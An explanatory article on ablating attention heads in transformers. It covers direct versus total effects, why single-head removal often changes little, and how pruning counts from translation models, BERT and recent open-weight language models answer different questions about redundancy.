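# Why removing one attention head from a transformer often changes nothing, and how to read head-ablation results

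## What an attention head does and what removing it measures

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer contains many small units called attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one word of a text to another. To find out what a particular head contributes, researchers switch it off in a trained model and see how the output changes. This procedure, called *ablation*, is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Switching off a single head usually changes the output very little. To interpret that result correctly, readers need to know what the head was adding to the computation and which two runs the experimenter compared.

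### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector for every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and defines it as the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer usually consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the *unembedding* to get a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits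 into probabilities for the next token.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model has to predict the next word from the vector at "in", and whatever that vector contains about the Colosseum must have got there through a head. The head's calculation has three steps. It multiplies the stream at every available position by a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by a second matrix W_O. Written out for position *i*:

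$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Here x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, and the weights A_ij, known as the attention pattern, are positive numbers that add up to one for each *i*. The head computes these weights from the stream by matching a "query" vector made at position *i* against a "key" vector made at each position *j*. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions the head reads from is separable from what it copies from them, but ablating the head's output discards both.

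Textbooks usually describe an attention layer differently: stack the results of all the heads into one long vector, then multiply by one large output matrix. The two descriptions are equivalent. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum with one term per head. That identity gives "removing a head" an exact meaning, since it deletes one term from a sum. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote the sum with a switch on every term:

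$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h \,\mathrm{Att}_h(x, q)$$

N_h is the number of heads in the layer, *q* is the vector at the position that receives the information, and each mask ξ_h is either 1 or 0. When every mask is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting ξ_3 to 0 replaces the third head's output with zeros. The other terms in that layer keep their values because heads in the same layer do not take each other's output as input. Later layers, however, receive a different input and may compute something different.

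### Which two runs the experimenter compares

*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes ablation as replacing a component's value with another while the trained model runs, then comparing performance with and without the replacement. For an attention head, the replacement can be zero, the head's average output (*mean ablation*), or the output the same head produces on a different input (*resample ablation*). None of these changes the model's weights, so the next run can start from the intact model.

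*Pruning* permanently removes components, often many of them, usually to make the model smaller or faster. Engineers sometimes train the model further afterwards. Michel and colleagues distinguish pruning from masking because the speedup comes from actually removing the heads.

An ablation changes the output by two routes. The head adds its own vector to the stream, and that vector feeds straight into the logits; later components also use the vector as input, and their outputs feed into the logits in turn. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the vocabulary for this from causal inference. Let Y be the quantity of interest, for example the logit of the correct next token on one prompt. Then, for a head,

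- total effect = Y with the head ablated and everything later recomputed, minus Y in the intact model;
- direct effect = Y with the head ablated and everything later held at its intact value, minus Y in the intact model.

An ordinary ablation experiment measures a head's total effect. The direct effect can be calculated without an ablation, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so the correct token's logit splits into one number per component plus a constant. Each number is the dot product of the component's output with the unembedding row for that token. The model also rescales the final vector just before the unembedding, but the calculation treats the scale as fixed. A head that raises the correct token's logit has a positive direct effect, and removing its output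 from the sum lowers the logit by that amount.

In their worked illustration, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components must have changed their outputs in a way that adds back the other 0.3, which the literature calls self-repair. The total effect can also exceed the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues note that a component writing at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the final prediction, because some later head must first carry its information across, but its total effect may still be large. Since neither effect limits the size of the other, readers need to know which one a paper measured when it reports a head's "importance".

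Most such measurements are part of *localisation experiments*, whose goal *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes as mapping meaningful behaviour to particular subcomponents of the model. A statement like "two heads in layer 9 supply the name of the city" also claims, usually implicitly, that the other heads don't supply it. Ablating one head tests only whether the behaviour gets worse when that head is missing and the rest of the model is free to respond.

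### Participation and necessity

A head *participates* in a behaviour if it contributes to the computation in the intact model. It is *necessary* if the behaviour degrades when someone removes it. In a model with no redundancy, the same components would meet both definitions. Two very small models show how a head can meet one definition but not the other.

In the first model, heads A and B each send a signal of 1, and the output is the larger of the two signals. Removing either head leaves the output at 1 because the other still sends its signal, while removing both reduces it to 0. In the second model, the output is the sum of the signals, and B sends 0 while A is working and 1 when A is removed. For comparison, the table also includes a model whose output is the sum of two constant signals.

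| Model | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two signals, both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends 1; B sends 1 only when A is gone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of two signals, both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network that works by adding vectors can still produce "the larger of two signals" if a later component saturates. If that component outputs A + B up to a ceiling of 1, the first row of the table follows exactly. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this case with neurons whose joint effect sits on the flat upper part of a curve, where one more input makes little difference. Researchers who study circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a task, call this arrangement an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define it by the property in the table: the effect on the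 result ends only when every input is gone. They call the plain sum an ADDER gate, where removing any input changes the result.

Mueller connects the first toy to an old puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that counts something as a cause only if the outcome depends on it would count neither throw as a cause, which seems wrong. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The second toy matches a different case, *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. McGrath and colleagues use a toy almost identical to the second, in which the second term stays at zero while the first has its normal value and supplies the missing amount otherwise.

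In the first toy model, both heads participate and neither is necessary. In the second, only A participates, but it is still not necessary. The first two rows of the table are identical, so an experimenter who records only the output cannot tell these models apart, even by removing both heads together. Recording B's signal would distinguish them, because removing A leaves that signal at 1 in the first model but raises it from 0 to 1 in the second.

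A restoration experiment also separates the two toys. It starts with both heads set to zero, then gives one of them back the output it had in the intact model. In the first toy, restoring either head brings the output back to 1. In the second, restoring A does, but restoring B changes nothing because its output in the intact model was zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish components that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and stress that neither property implies the other.

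Mueller (2024) considered preemption already observed in language models, but simultaneous overdetermination not yet attested in large ones. He expected several causes of one effect to add up more often than they duplicate each other, which would leave each of them detectable. This additive case is the third row, but even there a head's effect can be too small to notice. If fifty heads contribute equally to a behaviour and their contributions simply add, removing one head removes two per cent of the signal, which a coarse measure such as accuracy on a few hundred examples could easily miss. A head can therefore participate and still appear unnecessary because its share is small, even when no other head duplicates its work or takes over after it is removed.

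The same caution applies to evidence that a component participates in a computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that when methods rank components by the size of their output, a component with a large activation may not be causally necessary. Even when a head is necessary, that doesn't establish what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses ablation to find heads worth studying and treats why they matter as a separate question that needs its own tests.

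### Three questions inside the word "redundant"

Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performs about as well without it. The phrase "given the rest of the model" is easy to leave out when retelling this, but calling a head "redundant" without it conflates three questions.

Does performance hold up without this head alone? One ablation run over the test data answers that, with every other head in place.

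Removing heads one at a time cannot show whether a model would still work without many of them at once. In the first toy example, the model can lose either head but not both. Michel (2020) makes the same point about whole networks in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a later account for general readers, where removing heads in many layers is likely to have a compounding effect. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single removals, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. A harmless joint removal also does not show that each head in the set would be harmless to remove by itself. If one head adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the logit by 1.

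Testing whether performance holds up without many heads after further training measures what a smaller network can learn to do, because the training changes the weights. In the plain sum in the third row of the table, removing A reduces the output to 1. Further training could double B's signal and bring the output back to 2, even though B did not supply A's part of the output in the original model. The recovery is therefore not evidence about what the original heads did, so it can't be used in a localisation experiment, though this may not matter to an engineer who wants a model that costs less to run.

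### Why the usual result has to be known first

Whether any of these results is surprising depends on what usually happens when a head is removed. The *base rate* is the share of heads in a stated class whose removal has an effect of a stated size. Suppose that in some model, removing any one of 5 heads in 100 lowers accuracy by at least one point. An experimenter who removes one head and sees no such drop has learned little specific to that head, because 95 heads in 100 would give the same result. A drop of a point would be more informative, unless the experimenter had already tried forty heads, since about two of those would be expected to produce one. If 60 heads in 100 had an effect of that size, the absence of a drop would need explaining.

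The rate depends on both the class of heads and the threshold. A rate measured across all heads in a translation model, using zeros as the replacement and accuracy as the measure, may not hold for late-layer heads in a chatbot when their outputs are resampled and the effect is measured on a logit. The comparison heads must match the head under test in the respects that could change the result. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* applies the same standard to claims based on editing heads. An edit at the chosen heads supports a localization claim only if equally well-chosen edits at random heads have less effect.

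## The first counts: translation models and BERT

In the spring of 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig reported that removing one head from a trained transformer, without further training, hardly changed its scores. A specialist could reasonably have expected the removal to wreck the model. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a post on a machine translation blog from the same month, predicted that removing a head this way "would certainly break the model immediately". The post argued that the other components had adapted to whatever the head produced, so losing even a source of noise would do harm. A NeurIPS reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper doubted that most translation researchers would have thought to try the test.

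Their counts, and those of two other groups in the same year, led people to expect that most heads are dispensable. The models were small by current standards and did translation, classification and summarisation, so the counts are of historical interest but a poor base rate for the current language models that the next section covers.

### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues studied two trained models. The first translates English into French, using an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one token by token. The encoder and decoder have six layers each, and each attention layer has 16 heads. Encoder heads carry information between positions in the English sentence, decoder heads carry it between positions in the French text written so far, and encoder-decoder heads carry it from the English to the French. The model has 96 heads of each type,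 or 288 in all.

The second model, BERT, has only an encoder, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its makers trained it to fill in blanked-out words. Michel and colleagues trained it further on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros, ran the test set and compared scores. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the model's output also occur in a human translation, penalises output that is too short, and runs from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a single head changed that score significantly (p < 0.01) for eight of the 96 encoder heads, and in four of those cases the score improved. The largest loss was 0.53 points, about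 1.5 per cent of the score, and the largest gain was 0.24. None of the other 88 removals changed the score by more than 0.19.

With 96 tests at the one per cent level, chance would produce about one significant result even if no head mattered, so one of the eight may well be a false alarm. Michel and colleagues tested significance by resampling the test sentences a thousand times, with replacement, and checking how consistently one version of the model beat the other. The same 0.15-point change could therefore be significant for a head in layer 2 but not for two heads in layer 6. As a base rate, zeroing a head did detectable harm for about 4 heads in 100 in this encoder, measured by BLEU on one set of news articles, though the test may have missed smaller real effects.

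For BERT, Michel and colleagues published a histogram of accuracies instead of a count of significant heads. They later summarized the result by saying that very few heads had any actual effect.

Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a second dataset for each model: Reddit comments for translation, and MultiNLI sentences from unfamiliar sources for BERT. A head's effect on one dataset correlated with its effect on the other at above 0.5. Chance differences on one test set would not carry over to another, so heads do seem to differ in importance, even though most of the individual differences are too small to be statistically significant. The two datasets in each pair belong to the same task, however, so this result does not justify calling the top heads "universally" important, as the paper does. A head that matters little for translating news and Reddit comments could still matter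 for another task.

### Keeping only one head in a layer

They then kept only the best head in one attention layer at a time, zeroing the other 15 (or 11, in BERT) and leaving every other layer whole. For 14 of the translation model's 18 attention layers, this changed BLEU by less than a quarter of a point. No layer of BERT showed a significant loss, although the worst one lost 0.96 percentage points of accuracy, which some readers would count as a change.

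The last encoder-decoder layer behaved very differently. With only its best head left, the translation model's score fell by 13.56 BLEU points, more than a third. The layer's 16 heads use the English sentence just before the model picks a French word, and no single head can replace all 16.

The best-known finding of Michel and colleagues' paper is that some layers can manage with a single head. A reviewer complained that they had used the test set to pick the best head and had tested only one layer at a time. In an appendix, they chose the head on separate data instead. All 12 BERT layers could still manage with one head, but only 9 of the 18 layers in the translation model could, and the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points. The second complaint still applies. Each run kept all the heads in the other layers, so the results can't show that a model with one head in every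 layer would work.

### Removing heads across the whole model

To find out how many heads a model can lose altogether, Michel and colleagues needed an order in which to remove them. Their order comes from a *gradient importance score*. Take the mask ξ_h from the previous section, which is 1 when head *h* is on and 0 when it is off, and let L be the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The quantity of interest is how much the loss changes on a typical example when the mask goes from 1 to 0. Instead of switching the head off, they measured the slope of the loss at ξ_h = 1 and assumed that the loss continues in a straight line:

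$$\text{average of } \bigl|L_{\text{on}}-L_{\text{off}}\bigr| \;\approx\; I_h = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \text{average of } \left|a_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

The averages run over examples, L_on and L_off are the loss with the head on and off, and a_h is the head's output vector. The last form follows from the chain rule. It multiplies the head's output vector by the sensitivity of the loss to that vector, so a head scores low if its output is tiny or if a change in the direction of that output barely affects the loss. The absolute value is inside the average because otherwise the effects of a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others would cancel out. This method is faster than removing heads one at a time, since it scores all 288 heads with one forward and one backward pass per example instead of 288 forward passes.

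The method's drawback is its straight-line assumption, which fails where a later component saturates. The previous section described a model that outputs A + B up to a ceiling of 1, with both signals at 1. Turning A down slightly leaves the sum above the ceiling, so the slope for A is zero, as is the slope for B. Both heads therefore rank lowest, and removing the lowest-ranked heads in one batch eliminates the behaviour completely. Recomputing the scores between batches helps, because the output responds to B once A is gone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan did this when they ran the method as a baseline for *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021).

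The scores are also specific to one trained network. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), a study of dialogue summarisation, found that the importance maps for BART-large varied somewhat with the random seed and learning rate.

Michel and colleagues normalised this score within each layer, ranked all the heads by it, and removed them ten per cent at a time without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent, or about 58 heads in each case, before performance suffered noticeably. Past that point, performance fell sharply.

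They also tried ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, but that order worked less well. Noise may be part of the reason, since most of the single-head differences were tiny. A head's effect in an otherwise complete model also need not predict its effect after fifty others have been removed.

How many heads BERT can lose depends on the task. An appendix covers three more tasks. BERT could lose up to 60 per cent of its heads on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), and up to 50 per cent on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same).

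All these percentages depend on the search procedure as well as the network, since a better search might find a larger set of heads that the same model can do without. Li and colleagues argue that the greedy ranking "significantly underestimates" the number of removable heads. Their pruner uses gradient descent to learn a weight for every head, given a fixed number of heads to keep, and it can do this with the model's parameters frozen. They report that it did better than the greedy ranking when the parameters were frozen, especially when few heads remained.

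Of the three kinds of attention, encoder-decoder attention was the most sensitive to pruning. When Michel and colleagues pruned only encoder-decoder heads, translation quality collapsed once more than 60 per cent were gone. They could remove 80 per cent of the heads from encoder or decoder self-attention and still get BLEU scores of around 30. It is fair to say the model still produced readable translations, but the removed heads should not be called redundant, because the score fell by about six points.

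Finally, Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model at every stage of its training. In the first two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the BLEU score. If this pattern is general, the division between heads that matter and heads that don't develops during training and doesn't come simply from having many heads. But the evidence comes from one small model, and a reviewer of the paper found the proportional decline hard to see in the plot and the choice of the tenth epoch unexplained.

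### Learned gates and further training

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, get much larger numbers with a very different procedure. Their main model translates English into Russian and has 48 encoder heads, eight in each of six layers. They multiply each head's output by its own *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same for every sentence. Then they train the network further with a penalty on nonzero gates.

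Ideally the penalty would be the number of gates that aren't zero. Gradient descent cannot work with a count, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful slope. Voita and colleagues get round this by making each gate random during training. They draw its value from a distribution with a lump of probability at exactly 0 and another at exactly 1, and they let training adjust the distribution's parameter φ. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with φ, so the sum of these probabilities can stand in for the count:

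$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda \sum_{i}\bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr)$$

θ stands for the ordinary weights of the network, L_xent is the usual translation loss, and λ sets the penalty for open gates, so a higher λ leaves fewer heads. The experimenters started from a fully trained model. By the end, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully shut, so they could delete the heads behind the shut ones. In the encoder experiments, they kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not compensate for the deleted heads, but the encoder's weights kept changing throughout.

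On news text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, keeping only 4 heads lowered it by 0.25. The encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no attention heads left and could no longer move information between positions.

Voita and colleagues had already sorted the encoder heads by what they attend to. *Positional* heads put their greatest weight on the token directly before or after the current one at least 90 per cent of the time. *Syntactic* heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on the typical distance between such words would. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, and an encoder with 17 heads left still had all of these functions.

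Voita and colleagues noticed that with fewer heads, some functions "drift". Positional heads, for example, start tracking grammatical relations as well. A surviving head may therefore be doing work that a deleted head used to do, having learned it during the further training. So the experiment doesn't quite show that the surviving heads did the important work in the original network and the others did little.

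Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the model, including those in the decoder. On news text, the full model scored 29.6 BLEU, and the pruned model scored 29.62 with 75 heads and 28.90 with 26. Pruning removed encoder heads first and encoder-decoder heads last, which agrees with what Michel and colleagues saw without retraining. Voita and colleagues then trained new models from scratch with the same reduced sets of heads. These did worse than the pruned models every time, scoring 28.41 with 26 heads. A network can therefore benefit from having many heads during training even if it can later do without most of them.

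### Heads that start to matter after pruning

In a smaller study, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of experiment on a model that writes short summaries of news articles. They scored the model with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how much of the wording of a human-written summary also appears in the model's.

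The researchers first switched off heads one at a time in the intact model. Only one head changed the score significantly, and the model's designers had trained it specifically to copy words out of the article. Removing any of the others made no significant difference, even when the head appeared to have a clear specialty, such as attending to place names.

Baan and colleagues then applied Voita's gates to 64 heads, half in the encoder and half linking the decoder to the encoder. Training closed 34 gates, including the one on the place-name head, yet ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches, fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. When they repeated the one-at-a-time test on the remaining 30 heads, removing any one of six now caused a significant drop. Most of the six were positional heads.

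None of those six had mattered before. The deleted heads may have duplicated their work, so that removing the duplicates made these six necessary, or the training that closed the gates may have shifted new work onto them. Baan and colleagues changed the set of heads and the weights together, so their result can't distinguish between these explanations. Zeroing the same 34 heads in the original model, with no training, and then testing the remaining 30 would have helped distinguish them. Under either explanation, whether a head is redundant depends on which other heads are present, so a finding from the full network can't be relied on once the network changes.

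They also trained a variant in which heads can give most positions a weight of exactly zero, so that each head reads from only a few words. In this variant, more heads mattered individually (nine), but the gates also closed more heads (43 out of 64), again with little effect on the score. The number of heads that matter individually therefore cannot be used to infer how many can be removed together, or the reverse.

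### Which question each count answers

The previous section distinguished three questions that are easily confused because the word "redundant" is used for all of them. When we sort the 2019 results by question, they no longer look like competing estimates of the same quantity.

| Question | Experiment | Weights retrained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does performance hold without this head alone? | Michel and colleagues, translation encoder | No | 4 of 96 removals do significant harm, 4 help |
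| | Baan and colleagues, summarisation | No | Only the copying head matters |
| Does it hold without many heads at once? | Michel and colleagues, translation | No | Up to about 20% of heads can go |
| | Michel and colleagues, BERT | No | Up to 40–60%, depending on the task |
| Does it hold without many heads after further training? | Voita and colleagues, translation encoder | Yes | 38 of 48 can go for 0.15 BLEU |
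| | Baan and colleagues, summarisation | Yes | 34 of 64 can go |

The translation results show most clearly why figures from different rows should not be mixed. About 96 per cent of encoder heads can be removed one at a time without significant harm, and 79 per cent can be removed together if the encoder is retrained, but only about 20 per cent of the heads in a whole translation model can be removed together without retraining. The models differ, so the gaps between these figures are not exact measurements, but they are far too large to ignore.

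*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes a related distinction between a head's importance when the other heads are held fixed, as in Michel's work, and its importance when they can adapt, as in Voita's. It argues that the second is more practical, since nobody trains a transformer to function with one head disabled and a group of heads may jointly represent one transformation. Letting the other heads adapt works for making a model smaller, but not for a localisation experiment, because retraining changes the network under study. According to the same paper, there is mostly no strong link between a head's importance and its interpretability when the other heads are fixed, whereas the heads that survive joint training tend to have functions people can name.

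### How the numbers changed in retelling

These distinctions are easily lost when a later paper summarises the work in one sentence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the field and says that Michel and colleagues showed 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads to be removable with minimal loss. The original paper gives 40 per cent for MultiNLI, and the highest figure for any task in its appendix is 60 per cent.

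The figure of 70 to 90 per cent is wrong as an account of what Michel and colleagues found, though similar numbers can arise in other ways. Keeping one head out of 12 removes 92 per cent of the heads in a layer, but only in that layer. Li and colleagues removed more than 90 per cent of BERT's heads and still got about 80 per cent accuracy on MultiNLI, but they used a different pruning method, and that accuracy is a few points below what BERT models of this size usually reach.

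The review describes Voita's work even less accurately. According to Kadem and Zheng, Voita and colleagues ablated each of the 48 heads separately, found that 17 caused substantial drops, 13 moderate ones and 18 minimal ones, and then removed the weakest heads step by step, testing after each removal. Voita's paper contains no such experiment. Voita and colleagues ranked heads by tracing the model's predictions back through the network, and pruned them with learned gates, a method that Kadem and Zheng describe more or less correctly elsewhere in the review. Kadem and Zheng also say that the process removed "79% of the model", but that figure refers to 38 of the 48 encoder heads. Those 38 are 26 per cent of all the model's attention heads, and the model has many other parameters. They report 92 per cent of the original performance with 17 per cent of the heads, but the nearest result in Voita's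 table is about 98 per cent of the BLEU score with 18 per cent of the heads.

Voita and colleagues found that positional heads were among the most important and the last to be removed, but Kadem and Zheng mistakenly list them among the least important in that study. The study also found that functions moved between heads during further training. It has been wrongly credited with discovering backup heads that become active only under ablation, but movement during training is not evidence that anything in a network with fixed weights compensates for a missing head.

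## Counts in current language models, and heads that are idle

Nearly all current large language models are *decoder-only*, meaning that a single stack of layers reads the text from left to right and predicts each next token. Researchers have published few counts for these models as simple as Michel and colleagues' eight significant heads out of 96. In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers often zero heads one at a time, but usually to find an interesting head, so they describe the most striking cases and don't report how many heads had an effect. Counts of how many heads a model can lose together are easier to find. Some of the heads in those counts write almost nothing on the test inputs, which is the simplest explanation for a null result.

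### Counts from ablation sweeps

In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed, one at a time, every head in the first layer, the last layer and layers 5 and 15 of four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested each altered model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy often stayed the same or rose, but zeroing head 3 of the first layer cut accuracy to near zero.

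The rises may be partly luck. Zeroing one head in layer 15 of the smallest model raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues picked this example from many heads and seven subjects. Each subject has only about 70 questions on average. With so many comparisons on so few questions, some heads would appear to do harm even if none did.

Other sweeps cover more heads. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) zeroed each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of a multilingual model, one at a time, and tested every version on 500 English and 500 Hindi questions. It skipped the earlier layers only to save time. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) zeroed single heads in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Both papers plot their results instead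 of listing exact numbers, so the table below has gaps.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, does state a threshold. The experiment alters the model's internal representation of an object, measures how much the answer changes, and then zeroes heads one at a time to find any that were blocking the change. In four layers of InternVL3-8B, one head out of 128 passed the threshold. (The paper counts 124 others, but four layers of 32 heads would leave 127.) No head passed in nine layers of LLaVA-OV-7B. These counts cover heads whose removal lets a change through, so they are a poor guide to how many removals do harm.

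*Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated increasingly large sets of heads together in a reasoning model with 1,920 heads. Removing 128 heads did not significantly change the model's accuracy on MATH problems from the baseline of 64.1 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that baseline runs from 56 to 72 per cent, so the test could have missed a loss of several points. Removing 256 random heads lowered accuracy to 52.7 per cent, an 11-point drop that the paper calls small. Removing 512 control heads lowered it to 37 per cent.

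A careful search finds much larger sets of removable heads. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze the weights of three older models and learned an on/off gate for every head. They trained the gates to shut off as many heads as possible without raising *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On separate Wikipedia text, shutting off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads this way lowered perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing 729 heads at random raised it to 146.82.

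However, the intact model could continue 5,590 memorised passages word for word from their first 16 tokens, while the model without those 729 heads could continue only 315. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of 558 heads. Each set is therefore redundant only for the text used to select it.

The table also includes two broader studies. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) zeroed quiet heads in 14 models, and *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fitted adjustable gates to four models. A dash marks a missing threshold or count.

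| Source | Model | Task | Removal | Threshold | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* | InternVL3-8B, 4 layers | Spatial questions about images | Zero, one at a time | Change above 0.03 | 1 of 128 affected |
| *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* | LLaVA-OV-7B, 9 layers | Spatial questions about images | Zero, one at a time | Change above 0.03 | None affected |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 4 layers | MATH500 | Zero, one at a time | — | — |
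| *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* | Multilingual model, last 12 layers | Questions in English and Hindi | Zero, one at a time | — | — |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | MMLU | Zero, one at a time | — | — |
| *Thought Anchors* | Reasoning model, 1,920 heads | MATH | Joint | No significant drop | 7% removable |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B | Wikipedia text | Joint, learned on/off gates | No rise in perplexity | 61%, 39% and 37% removable |
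| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 14 models, 0.5B to 14B | MMLU | Joint, heads chosen anew for each input | Accuracy within 1% | 12% removable on average |
| Nam and colleagues | Four Llama 3 models, 1B to 8B | Syntax, commonsense, mathematics | Learned gates from 0 to 1 | Score of at least 0.5 | 26%, 27% and 53% facilitating |

All these models have open weights, and the named ones have at most about 15 billion parameters. The rates may differ in the largest commercial models.

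### Causal Head Gating

Like Voita and colleagues, Nam and colleagues put a gate between 0 and 1 on each head, but they freeze the model's weights and train only the gates. They train them on examples of one task, so that the model gives the correct text a high probability. The gate on a useful head stays near 1, and the gate on a harmful head moves towards 0. If a head makes no difference, training leaves its gate where it is. A head with a gate near 1 may therefore be essential or may not matter at all.

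To resolve this, they add a second term to the loss:

$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the correct continuation, and G_ℓ,h is the gate on head *h* in layer ℓ. The function σ⁻¹, the inverse of the sigmoid, rises as a gate opens. Through the λ term, opening a gate lowers the loss when λ is positive and raises it when λ is negative. The researchers clip this term to keep it small next to the first one, so it should decide a gate's position only when the gate has little effect on the task.

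They fit the gates with λ = 0 to get a common starting point. From there they run one fit with pressure towards open, which gives the gates G⁺, and another with pressure towards closed, which gives G⁻. Comparing the two fits sorts the heads:

| Role | G⁺ (pressure to open) | G⁻ (pressure to close) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
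| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 has an irrelevance score of G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) = 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. One passage of the paper misprints the formula as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would pick out heads that stay open under pressure to close and shut under pressure to open.

As a check, Nam and colleagues started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads off in order of score. The probability of the correct text fell as they switched off facilitating heads, hardly changed with irrelevant ones, and rose with interfering ones.

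They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds. The first two columns below give the share of heads with a score of at least 0.5. The last two show how consistently heads counted as facilitating, given as a range across the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
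| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

Mathematics needs about twice as many heads as the other tasks. Nam and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, but the task is also broader. To produce a full worked solution, the model has to read English, reason in steps and write formulas, and a head that helps with any of these counts as facilitating.

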